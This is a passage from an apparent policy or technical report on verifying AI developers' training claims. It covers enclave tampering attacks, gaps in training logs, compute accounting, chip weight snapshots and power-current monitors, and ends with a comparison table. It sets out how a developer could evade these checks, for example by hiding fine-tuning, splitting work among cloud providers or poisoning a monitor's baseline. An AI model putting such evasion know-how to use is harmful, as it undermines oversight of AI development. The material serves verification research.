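Current enclaves sign a record of how they started, which doesn't rule out tampering afterwards. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026), by the PAL\*M team, describes how an attacker who exploits a flaw in a common machine-learning library could swap the weights after the enclave has measured them, without changing the signed record. The team built a monitor that checks the program's writes to memory as it runs. For small neural networks, the monitor roughly doubled the time needed to answer a request. The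 team did not test it on the training of language models.

Enclaves are also vulnerable to people with physical access to the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack that defeated the latest protections from all three major chip makers, though it requires control of the operating system as well as physical access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, and that fixing the weakness requires changing the processor's hardware.

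Guards help protect a data centre against intruders, but not against a developer that owns it and wants to forge evidence about its own training, because the guards work for that developer. The evidence would be stronger if a separate cloud company ran the machines or an inspector had sealed them.

Everyone also has to trust the manufacturers, because Intel and NVIDIA design the hardware and vouch for its keys. NVIDIA also sells chips to the companies whose claims it would be supporting. Srivastava and colleagues point out that extracting the signing key from even one GPU can destroy the guarantee. These weaknesses don't matter much for honest mistakes, such as the accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI.

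### What a true log can leave out

A fully accurate log can still be incomplete. The developer might leave out an earlier run, a dataset or a final round of fine-tuning, and checking the logged steps would not reveal the omission.

Fine-tuning after the log ends is the easiest omission to detect, because it changes the weights. The verifier compares the fingerprint of the last logged weights with the fingerprint of the model serving customers. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system can also sign a model's answers, so a developer could link each answer to the logged weights without publishing the weights. Companies often compress a model before release, and the log has to include that step because it also changes the fingerprint. Signing the compression of Llama-3.1-8B with this system took about 5% extra time.

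The log also has to start early enough. To check Moonshot's claim about hacking data, for example, a verifier would need the logs for both Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, going back to the random starting weights.

Separate runs are harder to find. A developer could train an undeclared model, use it to write training data, and log only the finished dataset. The log would correctly record which data were used but not where they came from.

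### Accounting for all the computation

Compute accounting looks for undeclared runs by comparing the work a developer's chips could have done with the work in its logs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how this could support a claim that no forbidden training run took place. If the declared workloads account for the data centres' full capacity and none of them is forbidden, there was no capacity left for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that the verifier needs an independent figure for total use, for example one based on the number of chips.

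*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calculates a cloud customer's use as

computation = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. If 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second run for 30 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that falsely reported 38% could hide about 5 × 10²³ of them. That is enough to pretrain a model with 10 billion weights on more than 8 trillion tokens, so small errors in utilisation matter a lot.

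Compute accounting cannot detect a small round of fine-tuning. Training a model with 100 billion weights on a secret file of 15 million tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of that month's total. Matching the deployed weights to the log would reveal the fine-tuning if it happened after the log ended. But neither method would detect a small undeclared model that the developer used only to write training data.

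A developer could also rent chips elsewhere. Cloud providers' bills and usage records are useful evidence because the developer doesn't write them, but the developer could split its work among several providers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests that providers share information.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the weights in their memory. The developer would later have to show that each snapshot came from a declared training run. If each chip saved one snapshot a day at a random time, a two-hour secret run on 1,000 chips would leave about 83 snapshots, while a run of the same length on eight chips would have an even chance of leaving none. Shavit's plan also includes tracking chip sales to prevent secret stockpiling.

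Inspectors may be able to find undeclared work without looking inside the chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil to measure the current a GPU drew. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among declared requests to a model, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was recording what normal work looked like, the monitor could miss later training without any warning. Telling an undeclared training run from a declared one is presumably harder than telling training from answering requests.

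*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. This would make it harder to get a secretly trained model out unnoticed, though it wouldn't stop the secret training run itself.

The table compares these methods with the zero-knowledge proofs that rest on less trust.

| Method | What it reveals, and to whom | What it can show | Largest model tested |
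|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating training with a rounding log | Data, code, settings and weights, to the auditor | The logged training produced exactly these weights | 117 million weights |
| Proof of training data | Data, code, settings and weights, to the auditor | The declared data produced the model, apart from small additions | 1 billion |
| Signed log with 1% of steps repeated | Final weights and data fingerprints, to whoever checks the log | The steps followed one fixed procedure on the recorded data, apart from brief cheating | 2.02 billion |
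| Signed training in a secure enclave | Fingerprints, to anyone | The measured code turned the measured data into this model | 8 billion, for fine-tuning; about 43 billion in speed tests without signing |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every training step | The training algorithm, to anyone | The algorithm turned the committed data into the committed model | Just over 10 million |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | The architecture and score, to the auditor | How the model performs, not how the developer trained it | 13 billion, from timings of separate operations |
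| Compute accounting | The number of chips and the size of each run, to an inspector | No large training run is missing | Applies to data centres, not to one model |
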